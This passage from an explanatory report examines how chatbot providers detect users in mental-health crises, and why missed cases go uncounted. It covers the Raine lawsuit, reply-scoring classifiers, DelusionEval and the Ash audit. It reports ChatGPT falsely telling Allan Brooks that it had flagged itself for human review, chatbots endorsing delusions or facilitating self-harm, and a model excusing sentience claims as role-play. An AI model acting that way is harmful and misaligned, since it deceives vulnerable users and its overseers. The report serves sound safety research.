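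OpenAI told the institute that alerts work only after a parent's account and a teenager's have been linked for about three hours. Some of the new accounts had been linked for less time, which could explain why they produced no alerts. Others had been linked for longer, so the institute still believes that alerts depend on accumulated history. It also argues that a teenager who has used ChatGPT for months, but only for homework and video games, may be no better protected at a first disclosure than someone with a new account. That would be a serious gap for users with no known history, but the institute inferred it without testing such an account.

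If the institute is right, the alerts have the opposite weakness to a fixed threshold, because a system that waits for evidence to build up will be slow to react to a sudden, explicit statement. A service can avoid this by running both rules, so that either one very high score or a long run of slightly raised ones triggers an alarm, but it will then get the false alarms from both.

A system that keeps a record of a crisis also needs a way to detect when the crisis has ended. In the CUSUM example, normal scores would lower the sum by an average of only 0.5 a week, so the sum would take about 12 weeks to return to zero. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (November 2026) tests whether a chat model's support keeps up with a person's recovery, using simulations that draw on the long-term chat logs of 22 real users. Most earlier evaluations covered a single session, so they could not test this.

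### When a system detects a crisis and fails to act

Better detection helps only if it leads to action. The best-known example comes from the lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork the previous September.

According to the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), which Adam Raine's parents filed that August, OpenAI's system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90%. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The parents allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with him.

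If these figures are right, message-by-message detection did pick up his decline. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would have raised 181 alarms, and even a simple weekly count would have shown that he was getting worse. But the last photograph he uploaded, which showed his preparations, was a clear miss, allegedly scoring 0% for self-harm. The image alone gave the classifier too little information, but its meaning was obvious after months of messages about suicide.

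The figures are allegations, and it is uncertain what they measure. The complaint attributes the scores to live monitoring. But plaintiffs usually get a company's internal records only after they sue, so the family's lawyers may have produced the scores by running his chats through OpenAI's public moderation tool. In that case, the scores would show what a classifier could detect, not what OpenAI's systems detected or its staff knew at the time.

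OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's position that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. The complaint quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, so he is not a clear example of a user with no known history. OpenAI (2025) also says that the complaint quoted his chats selectively and that the excerpts need more context. Ostrovsky (2025) reported in *TIME* that the family later amended its complaint to allege that OpenAI had relaxed its self-harm safeguards in the months before he died.

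OpenAI and the family agree that if ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times, it detected the danger each time. They disagree about whether directing him to help was an adequate response.

The Stanford logs contain similar failures. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot acknowledged their painful feelings in 66.2% of cases, but it discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56.4%. In 9.9%, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. These percentages come from 69 messages, and most of the chats were with GPT-4o, which newer models have surpassed, so they are a poor guide to today's rates. Moore and colleagues note that many participants went through repeated crises while messaging the chatbot, and they doubt that showing a phone number is enough for everyone. They suggest that crisis responders could review flagged chats and join them.

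Human review is also a bottleneck. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read.

Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT may be another case of detection without action. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). He found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag messages that ChatGPT wrote to Brooks, though this doesn't establish that the tools were running on the chats at the time.

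## Monitoring what the chatbot says instead of how the user feels

The tools that Adler used on Brooks's chats score the chatbot's replies, not the user's messages. A company that uses them doesn't have to judge whether a user is or has ever been ill, so a user with no known history could be as well protected as anyone else. The company can also change the replies, though not what the user believes. If a man thinks he has made a historic discovery, for example, the company can stop its chatbot from agreeing with him.

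### What the classifiers found in Allan Brooks's chats

*An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brooks, a small-business owner with no known psychiatric history, spent about 300 hours on the conversation and later worried that he had an undiagnosed disorder. Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, analyzed the conversation with classifiers that OpenAI released in 2025 as part of research with MIT. They detect sycophancy and other qualities in a chatbot's replies that can reinforce delusions. According to *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* (Landymore), the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming his "uniqueness".

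These shares are hard to interpret without knowing how often the same classifiers flag ordinary chats, which neither article reports. If they flag 5% of ordinary replies for unwavering agreement, a reply in a conversation like Brooks's is 17 times as likely to be flagged, but if they flag 60%, it is only 1.4 times as likely. The ordinary rate may well be high, because chatbots tend to agree with users in general. In a study reported by Fortune (2026), they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The study covered 11 models, and its prompts included 2,000 based on Reddit posts in which other Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong (Stanford University, 2026).

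Adler argues that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the problem, but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI told Nolan that the chats involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress.

When Brooks began to doubt the formula, he demanded that ChatGPT report its own behaviour, and it told him that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way of doing this. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff, describing the psychological harm in detail, but received generic advice, such as how to change the name ChatGPT called him. A monitor of the chatbot's replies therefore has to run outside the chat model, and someone has to act on its results.

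### A detector for eight behaviours

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) developed a more systematic version of this approach at Microsoft. They argue that a company can observe chatbot behaviour that plausibly leads to psychological harm, but can't observe the harm directly, because it depends on the person and may develop over many conversations. They chose eight such behaviours and wrote rules for what counts as each.

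| Behaviour | Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming consciousness | Saying it wants to keep existing | Summarising a debate about machine consciousness |
| Claiming human experience | Recalling its childhood | Telling a story clearly framed as an illustration |
| Claiming a body | Saying its hand is on the user's back | Describing the hardware it runs on |
| Claiming emotions | "I miss you" | "I'm happy to help" |
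| Reinforcing attachment | Asking the user to stay because it would be lonely | Offering to continue later |
| Encouraging users to replace people | Saying it is better to talk to than friends | Saying it can complement other support |
| Promising unconditional agreement | "I will always back you up" | Supporting one particular decision |
| Encouraging privacy violations | Explaining how to track someone secretly | Discussing privacy risks in general |

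The eight behaviours do not include confirming a false belief. A reply telling Brooks that his formula was revolutionary would match none of them, because even the rule on agreement requires a promise about the future. Akpinar and colleagues say their list is not exhaustive. They chose behaviours that a rater could recognise in a single reply, and recognising a delusion usually takes more context.

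Labelled examples of these behaviours are scarce, so the researchers generated them. For each behaviour, software produced 700 single prompts and 300 longer scenarios designed to provoke it. The researchers ran these on chat models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and collected 47,062 replies. A language model checked each reply three times for every behaviour, and the majority result became the label. One person then labelled a sample of 644 replies and agreed with the language model on 92.4% of the labels.

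The best detector works in two stages. First, a classifier that needs little compute converts the reply into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning and scores it for each behaviour. The threshold is set low enough to pass at least 90% of true cases in the tuning data. A language model, the "judge", then checks only the cases that pass, and the detector flags those the judge confirms.

On replies that the team had kept out of training and tuning, the two-stage version had a precision of 0.86 and a sensitivity of 0.76, both averaged over the eight behaviours. The judge alone had a precision of 0.80 and a sensitivity of 0.78. The two-stage version therefore raised fewer false alarms with only slightly lower sensitivity. It also needed 73% fewer calls to the judge, and 97% fewer on ordinary chats, where few replies pass the first stage.

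The detector therefore misses about one in four instances, but like the Sword Health detector, if it misses one harmful reply, it can still flag a later one. Its misses matter more if it repeatedly fails to detect the same kind of reply.

### Why repeated flags say more than single ones

Akpinar and colleagues also tried the detector on real conversations. It flagged at least one behaviour in 14.9% of 6,237 replies to people in delusional spirals. In WildChat, a public collection of general conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it flagged 1.5% of 10,066 replies.

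This tenfold difference is encouraging but hard to interpret. The first set comes from *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), which deliberately selected passages in which the chatbot behaved badly, for example by claiming to be sentient, so some of the difference comes from the selection. Most of the selected replies also came from GPT-4o, a different model from those in WildChat. The 1.5% figure is puzzling because the two-stage detector flags a reply only when the judge agrees, yet the judge alone flagged just 0.4% of the WildChat replies. One of these figures is probably wrong. If the true rate for the two-stage detector is 0.4% or lower, the difference is more than tenfold.

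A single flag is weak evidence in any case. At a rate of 1.5%, a healthy user who received 100 replies a week would have about a 78% chance of at least one flag, if flags were independent. But in the delusional conversations they were not independent. Akpinar and colleagues measured this with a ratio called lift:

lift = chance of a behaviour in the next reply, given that it was flagged in this one / overall chance of that behaviour

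A lift of 1 means that one flag gives no information about the next. The lowest lift was about 3.6, for claiming emotions, and the highest was 7.3, for reinforcing attachment. Different behaviours also appeared in the same reply 3.6 to 15.3 times as often as they would by chance.

An invented example shows why this favours tracking over time. Suppose 0.07% of users are in a delusional spiral, and the detector flags a behaviour in 5% of replies in spirals and 0.5% of replies in ordinary chats. One flag multiplies the odds of a spiral by ten, but the chance is still only 0.7%. Suppose also that in a spiral, a flag makes the next reply five times as likely to be flagged (a lift of 5), which is a 25% chance. Two flags in a row then raise the chance of a spiral to about 26% if flags in ordinary chats don't cluster at all, but to only about 7% if they cluster just as strongly.

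So it matters how flags cluster in ordinary chats, but the study reports clustering only for the delusional ones. A healthy user who enjoys a long romance with a fictional character could also produce runs of flags. Clustering also doesn't show that a conversation is getting worse. If a chatbot claims to have feelings throughout some conversations and never in others, flags will cluster even though nothing is escalating.

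### Distribution shift in the replies

Role-play is also where the detector's training data are weakest. Akpinar and colleagues left out prompts that explicitly asked for role-play or creative writing, in order to measure the model's own behaviour. They tested the detectors on 7,637 replies from Replika, a companion chatbot. On its own, the judge flagged 26.7% of these replies for claiming to have a body, far more than the trained classifiers did. Of the replies it flagged, 77% contained actions written between asterisks, as in a script, compared with 25% of the others.

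The researchers can't yet say whether the judge mistook stage directions for literal claims or the classifiers missed real claims because they had never seen this style. The unfamiliar style is the same kind of distribution shift that affects distress classifiers trained on support forums, except that here the text comes from the chatbot.

A company can't solve the problem by ignoring role-play, because some delusional spirals take that form. Moore and colleagues inspected the written reasoning of one model, Qwen3.5-397B, and found that the model frequently justified harmful replies as creative writing, metaphor or role-play. In one case, a user had just announced a plan to travel the world telling people about the chatbot's inception. The model wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative" it was alive.

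The researchers checked only replies that the detector had flagged, so its sensitivity outside the test set is unknown, but their results suggest that it is lower. On the delusional conversations, the judge alone flagged 21.5% of replies and the two-stage detector flagged 14.9%, so the first stage apparently discarded about three in ten of the replies that the judge would have flagged. Some of those were probably false alarms, but probably not all of them were. In a smaller set of replies from the same study population, a person confirmed 88% of the judge's flags and 97% of the two-stage detector's.

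### How newer models reply to the same users

Monitoring replies can also be used to test a chatbot before anyone is harmed. DelusionEval does this with transcripts from 18 users in the Stanford chat-log study. Moore and colleagues selected 677 conversation histories (589 of them unique), with an average of 18.6 messages each, to test for 16 behaviours. The model being tested receives the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply, which a language model then scores. For the next message, the test returns to the original transcript, so the new reply never affects what the user says.

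The table gives the percentage of replies that showed four of the behaviours, each measured on histories chosen for that behaviour.

| Replies from | Endorses a delusion | Attributes grand significance | Misrepresents its abilities | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 85.4% | 81.8% | 86.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 36.7% | 45.1% | 36.9% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 6.7% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
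| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 22.3% | 19.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 33.3% | 36.9% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 49.1% | 66.3% | 37.4% |

Every model in the table endorsed delusions less often than the original chatbots had, even GPT-4o, which had written about 64% of the original replies. The researchers expected this, since they had picked the worst passages and a second attempt at the same reply is usually less extreme. The original chatbots may also have had memories of earlier chats or hidden instructions that the test left out.

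GPT-4o's second attempt is therefore a fairer baseline than the original transcripts. GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed delusions, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so about a third as often as GPT-4o did on that attempt. Gemini 3.1 Pro was only slightly better than GPT-4o, and Grok 4.20 was much worse. Even OpenAI's own models did not improve steadily, as the rate of delusional behaviour, a wider category, rose from 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo to 50.3% for GPT-4o before falling to 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Companies have released newer models since these tests.

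The short histories probably make the models look safer than they are. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. For GPT-5.4, every 100 extra messages raised delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, even after the researchers allowed for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. However, a model that had replied sensibly from the start might never have ended up in such a conversation.

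DelusionEval also has a selection problem, because its source chats come from 18 users who all reported psychological harm and gave researchers their chats. If chatbots draw other people into delusions in different ways, and those people never realise it or never come forward, a model could do well on this test and still harm them.

### The same reply can harm one user and not another

An anxious student who asks whether she is losing her mind over an exam may be comforted to hear that she isn't crazy. GPT-4o gave Ms. A the same reassurance while she was looking for messages from her dead brother. Dohnány and colleagues attribute the harm to feedback between a chatbot's tendencies and a user's cognitive biases, which reinforces false beliefs in vulnerable people. Jared Moore, who led the work on DelusionEval, told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that sycophancy is a problem "for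 some users".

If they are right, no detector that reads only replies can identify who is being harmed. Akpinar and colleagues accept this: they have not linked their flags to what happened to users, and they warn against using flags to judge particular people or conversations. A company that followed this advice could not use the flags to decide which users to show a helpline number or whose relatives to contact.

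The objection is much weaker if the company changes the reply instead of singling out the user. A healthy person loses little if the chatbot declines to call his formula revolutionary, while someone in Brooks's position could gain a lot. Because false alarms do little harm, the company can set a low threshold without knowing who is vulnerable. This resembles Rose's strategy of lowering risk across a whole population. However, people who like role-play or a companion that says it misses them would lose something they enjoy, and there may be many of them.

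Monitoring the chatbot's replies still requires some judgement about the user, because a reply that endorses a delusion can read the same as an accurate one. Telling a mathematician that her proof is important may be accurate, but telling Brooks the same thing endorsed a delusion.

Monitoring replies works least well when the chatbot fails by leaving something out. If a user hints at suicide and asks for a recipe, a reply that contains only the recipe looks harmless. DelusionEval can score such omissions because the researchers selected histories in which they had confirmed that the user expressed suicidal or violent intent. A live service would first have to detect that intent in the user's messages, so it would still face the original problem.

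A service could monitor both sides of the conversation. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (Rath, Armstrong and Gorman, 2025) proposes a system that alternately scores the user's message and the chatbot's reply in light of the conversation so far. It checks for signs of a parasocial relationship, a one-sided emotional bond with the chatbot. Such a system could detect omissions, but it loses the privacy advantage that Akpinar and colleagues see in scoring only replies. That advantage is only partial, since a reply that offers condolences for a brother's death reveals the death.

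Better chatbots will make this kind of monitoring less informative about users. If a model endorses delusions in only 1% of its replies, the monitor will raise few flags. Few flags would be reassuring if the replies were what made people ill, but Ms. A's delusions returned while she was using GPT-5, largely without its encouragement. If many users are like her, people will keep becoming ill during conversations that contain no replies for the monitor to flag.

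## Why misses go uncounted and how they could be measured

If the classifier flags neither the user's messages nor the chatbot's replies, nobody at the company has a reason to read the conversation. The user may go to hospital, recover at home or die without the company learning that its classifier missed anything. The company can therefore know how often its flags are correct without knowing how many people the classifier misses.

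### Verification bias

Statisticians call this problem verification bias, which arises when only the people a test flags receive a proper check. In the earlier table of 1,000 invented conversations, reviewers who read every flagged conversation but no others would know how many of the flagged conversations involved harm, but not how many of the unflagged ones did.

| | Crisis | No crisis | Total |
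|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and reviewed | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged, not reviewed | ? | ? | 875 |

Precision is 64% whatever the missing numbers are. Sensitivity is 80 / (80 + missed crises), which is 94% if the classifier missed five crises, 80% if it missed 20 and 50% if it missed 80.

Counting only the misses that happen to come to light can overstate a classifier's sensitivity. If it caught 80 cases and two families write to the company about cases it missed, the company might put its sensitivity at 80 of 82, or 98%, however many other misses went unreported. Families are also more likely to write after a death than after a month of delusions that ended at home.

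The remedy is to read a random sample of the unflagged conversations and scale up the result:

estimated misses = unflagged conversations × share of the sample that shows a crisis

If reviewers read 175 of the 875 and found four crises, they would estimate 20 misses in total. Reviewers at a real service would have to read far more. In the imagined service with 100 million users, 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, only about one in 6,650 unflagged users is a miss. A reviewer who checked 100 users a day would find one about every three months.

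### Retraining on reviewed flags

Reviewed flags are convenient training data because they are already labelled, but a classifier trained on them will miss the same kinds of cases as the one that produced them. Suppose 1,000 users in crisis speak plainly and another 1,000 only hint, and the classifier flags 90% of the first group and 20% of the second. Reviewers then confirm 900 users who spoke plainly and 200 who hinted. Users who only hint are half of those in crisis but only 18% of the confirmed cases.

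The result is worse if the company uses unflagged conversations as examples of healthy users. The new training set then contains 800 faint crises labelled healthy and 200 labelled as crises, which teaches the next classifier to score faint signs of crisis lower. Precision could rise, and because it is the only figure the company can see, the company could mistake the change for an improvement. This is a risk of the method, but companies say little about how they retrain, so no one has shown that it has happened in a particular chatbot. Adding a random sample of unflagged conversations to each round of review would reduce the risk.

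### How many users a reviewer would have to check

At the weekly rates OpenAI reports, reviewers would have to check about 67,000 randomly chosen users to find 100 with explicit signs of suicidal planning (0.15%), and about 143,000 to find 100 with possible signs of psychosis or mania (0.07%), even if they recognised every case.

A sample of 100 cases is enough for a usable estimate. If the classifier had flagged 80 of them, its sensitivity would probably be between 71% and 87%. At five minutes per user, reading 67,000 users' chats would take about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. That is a lot for a university but not for a large AI company. By comparison, reviewing every flag in the imagined service with 99% specificity would take about 94,000 hours each week.

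Smaller samples often contain no misses even when the classifier has missed some users. If the true rate of misses among unflagged users is *p*, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians use 3/*n* as the approximate upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for *p*. This approximation is called the rule of three.

With 600 users and no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is 0.5%, more than three times a base rate of 0.15%. A classifier that never flagged anybody would have about a 41% chance of passing such a test, because that is the chance that a sample of 600 contains no one in crisis. To show that the classifier misses at most a tenth of cases at that base rate, reviewers would have to read the chats of about 20,000 unflagged users and find no misses.

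### The Ash audit

One company, Slingshot AI, has looked for misses by Ash, its chatbot designed for mental health support, and published what it found. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff et al., 2026) audited 20,000 real sessions with Ash, which has two detectors. The chat model is trained to offer crisis resources, and a separate classifier reads the user's messages and can trigger a banner.

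A language model judge checked each session four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Psychologists then read the sessions that the judge had flagged but the classifier had not.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge's flags needed, out of four readings | 1 | 3 |
| Sessions the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, also flagged by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
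| Sessions sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as missed by the classifier | 45 | 35 |
| Of these, no crisis resources from the chat model | 3 | 0 |

The classifier missed 80 confirmed cases, and the chat model gave crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three involved self-harm rather than suicide. In one, the user made an ambiguous reference to "SH" at the very end. In another, the model got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no hotline. In the third, it calmed the user without mentioning resources, though the user had received them a week earlier and did again three days later.

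The audit results are encouraging for the two detectors together but less so for the classifier alone. Psychologists did not check the 456 sessions that both the judge and the classifier had flagged. If all 456 were real cases, the classifier caught 456 of 536 cases among the sessions the judge flagged, or 85%. If half were false alarms, it caught 74%. This reverses the usual verification bias, because the researchers checked the classifier's misses but not its hits.

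The chat model sometimes detected risk that the classifier missed. One user had explained a private code of shapes and colours, in which black meant thinking intensely about self-harm and red meant being about to do it. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier did not trigger, but the chat model decoded the message and offered help.

Stamatis and colleagues put the failure rate of the whole system at 0.38%, or three of the 800 sessions the judge flagged. But psychologists found no risk in 264 of those sessions. Excluding those 264 sessions raises the rate to at least 0.56%, and the rate among the classifier's 80 confirmed misses is 3.8%. All these rates are low, but none includes cases the judge failed to flag, because nobody read those sessions at this stage.

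To look for such cases, the researchers gave clinicians 600 sessions drawn at random from the 20,000, without the software's decisions. The clinicians found six. The judge had flagged all six, and the chat model had given crisis resources each time.

With only six cases, the judge's measured sensitivity of 100% has a confidence interval of 54% to 100%. By the rule of three, the system failed in at most 0.5% of all sessions. But only 1% of the sampled sessions contained a case, so the system could have failed in about half of those without exceeding that limit. The researchers report results for the judge and the chat model on the six cases, but not for the classifier.

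Ash's users are also not a representative sample of chatbot users. They chose a mental health app, which is meant for talking about distress, and the audit included only those who had agreed to share data for research. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that these people may differ from other users in distress or trust. The audit does not cover delusions or mania and does not separate users by history. Four of its six authors work for Slingshot AI, which also helped fund a fifth author's research. Even so, the audit is the best published model for a company looking for its own misses, and a general chatbot's developer could do the same with a much larger random sample.

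### Simulated users and VERA-MH

Simulated users remove the need to search for hidden cases, because whoever writes the test decides which users are in crisis. VERA-MH, an open-source test from the mental health company Spring Health, uses ten user profiles written by clinicians. Each profile has a suicide risk level (none, low, high or immediate) and a tendency to disclose little, a moderate amount or a lot. One language model plays the user, and another scores the chatbot on five questions, such as whether it detects possible risk and whether it asks about that risk directly.

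*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked these scores against human judgement. Three clinicians each rated 90 conversations generated with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.81 between the main AI judge and the clinicians' consensus, about the same as the 0.77 among the clinicians themselves. The four AI judges tested still missed some harm, matching 77% to 85% of the clinicians' ratings of high potential for harm.

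Of the main judge's 98 ratings of high potential harm, none was for failing to recognise risk and 45 were for failing to ask whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. The models failed to ask in half of the conversations. These models are now old, but the pattern matters for counting misses because a direct question can turn a vague hint into a clear answer. A service that doesn't ask leaves its classifier and its auditors with less evidence.

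The simulated users were less convincing as a test of hidden distress. Clinicians' ratings of how much a user disclosed matched the profile only 36.5% of the time, barely better than picking one of the three levels at random. Risk levels matched in 71.6% of ratings, and when they didn't, clinicians nearly always saw less risk than the profile specified. Some of those conversations may be good portrayals of people who hide how bad things are, while others may be poor simulations by the language model, and the ratings can't be used to tell them apart.

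The profiles probably don't include anyone who starts well and gets worse. Each has one assigned risk level, and no conversation lasts more than 20 turns. A user may reveal suicidal thoughts late in a chat, but that user had them from the start. A better test would follow one simulated user through months of separate sessions, beginning with requests for help with spreadsheets and recipes, as the user's risk level rises from none to high.

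Even that test would depend on what its writers believe about first episodes. If they assume that people becoming manic talk about sleep, a classifier that looks for talk of sleep will pass. Bentley and colleagues, all of whom work for Spring Health and own shares in it, want to compare the simulations with real conversations that have more realistic base rates. Anyone using simulated results to estimate real misses needs that comparison first.

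### A study that could settle the question

A decisive study would sample users at random, whether or not the classifier had flagged them, and take their psychiatric history from medical records. Clinicians who had seen neither the records nor the classifier's scores would read the chats. The researchers would then check later records for hospital stays, new diagnoses, suicide attempts and deaths, and report every result separately for people with and without a psychiatric history.

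The study should produce two figures for each group. One is the share of crises visible in the text that the classifier flagged. The other is the share of harmed people whom it had flagged in some period before the harm, such as 30 days. If only the second figure were lower for ordinary users, the likely problem would be that their trouble doesn't show in what they type, and a better classifier might not help much.

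The sample size needed depends on how large a gap the researchers want to detect. The table shows the sizes that give an 80% chance of finding a real gap at the usual 5% significance level. It uses the base rates from the earlier invented population, 1% for users with a history and 0.1% for those without.

| Sensitivity with and without a history | Cases needed in each group | Users with a history to sample | Users with no known history to sample |
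|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 20 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 90% and 70% | 62 | 6,200 | 62,000 |
| 90% and 80% | 199 | 19,900 | 199,000 |

A study could thus find a 40-point gap with fairly few users. Finding a ten-point gap would take ten times as many, but a gap that size could still leave many people unprotected in a service with a billion users.

A smaller study could recruit people after they become ill. Hospitals could ask every patient admitted with psychosis or mania whether they had used a chatbot, and invite those who say yes to donate their chats. The company would then run its classifier on the chats at the threshold it uses in practice, and researchers would compare how often it flagged patients having a first episode with how often it flagged those having a relapse. This would take only dozens of patients in each group, instead of tens of thousands of users, because every patient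 recruited is already a case. The study would also need chats from people who stayed well, since otherwise a classifier that flags everyone would get a perfect score.

Hospitals would have to ask all such patients, not just those whose doctors suspect the chatbot, or the study would again select the most obvious cases. The study would still leave out people who recover at home and people who refuse to take part, which someone with paranoid delusions about surveillance has a particular reason to do. For people who died, relatives would have to agree and be able to find the chats.

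Privacy is the main obstacle to the larger design. To find 100 people in crisis at a base rate of 0.15%, reviewers would also have to read the private chats of more than 66,000 people who are not in crisis. Asking for consent first is fairer, but it makes the sample less representative.

Linking chats to medical records also requires knowing who the users are. The Ash researchers used data that did not identify anyone, which was part of the reason an ethics board exempted the study from fuller review. But this meant they could not find out what happened to users afterwards or contact someone whose transcript showed that they were in danger. An independent body could hold the key that connects chats to records, which would keep diagnoses from the company and chats from the hospital, though some users would still have good reason to worry about a leak.

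### What the law makes companies report

Laws could force companies to publish information they don't release voluntarily. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that all twelve American state laws on companion chatbots require a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to help. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Several of the twelve also cover dangers such as severe emotional crises, violence or eating disorders.

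California's SB 243 sets the most detailed reporting requirements. From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they follow (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). They must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but the law does not require them to report how accurate those methods are. Oregon and Washington will also require operators to publish the number of referrals, according to *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026).

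A count of referrals can't reveal misses. Suppose two services each have 100 million users, of whom 150,000 are in crisis, and each flagged user receives one referral.

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 50% |
| Specificity | 99.9% | 99.84% |
| Referrals to people in crisis | 135,000 | 75,000 |
| Referrals to other people | 99,850 | 159,760 |
| Total reported | 234,850 | 234,760 |
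| People in crisis missed | 15,000 | 75,000 |

The reports would look almost the same, even though service B misses five times as many people. Real counts are even harder to interpret, because one person can receive many referrals, as OpenAI says Adam Raine did. A rise from one year to the next could come from more crises, more users or a lower threshold.

An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required operators to report how often they had detected suicidal thoughts and to undergo regular audits by an independent third party, according to a California Legislature analysis. The final law includes neither requirement. The count of detections would not have helped measure misses, since it also leaves out everything the software failed to detect. The audits might have helped if the auditors had sampled unflagged conversations, but their stated purpose was to check compliance with the law.

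Audits have since returned in a California law for children, SB 1119, which bears Adam Raine's name and which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that operators must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and may be liable if they fail to act. A California Legislature digest written before the bill became law describes independent child safety audits and risk assessments that summarise any evaluation of each covered harm. *California bans addictive social media features for children under 16* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the governor's office calls the audit requirements the first in the country.

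These audits could examine misses, but the public may not see the results. According to the bill tracker GovBuddy's summary, *SB 1119* (2026), the audit reports are confidential, but the attorney general will publish an annual report starting in 2028. The law is about minors, so it was not written for someone like Allan Brooks or the Danish student. Adults may benefit indirectly, because operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026).

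A duty that begins with detection may also give operators a reason to detect less. An operator that detects a threat must alert a parent and risks a lawsuit if it doesn't, while an operator whose classifier misses the threat has nothing to report. The prospect of lawsuits after a death counters this incentive, since SB 243 lets people sue if an operator's violation of the law injures them. But a family would first have to learn that there had been a threat to detect.

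A more useful report would include how many randomly chosen users the operator checked, how many of them clinicians judged to be in crisis, and how many of those the classifier flagged. Operators can't add these figures to their SB 243 reports, which may include "only the information listed" in the law, but they could publish them on their websites.
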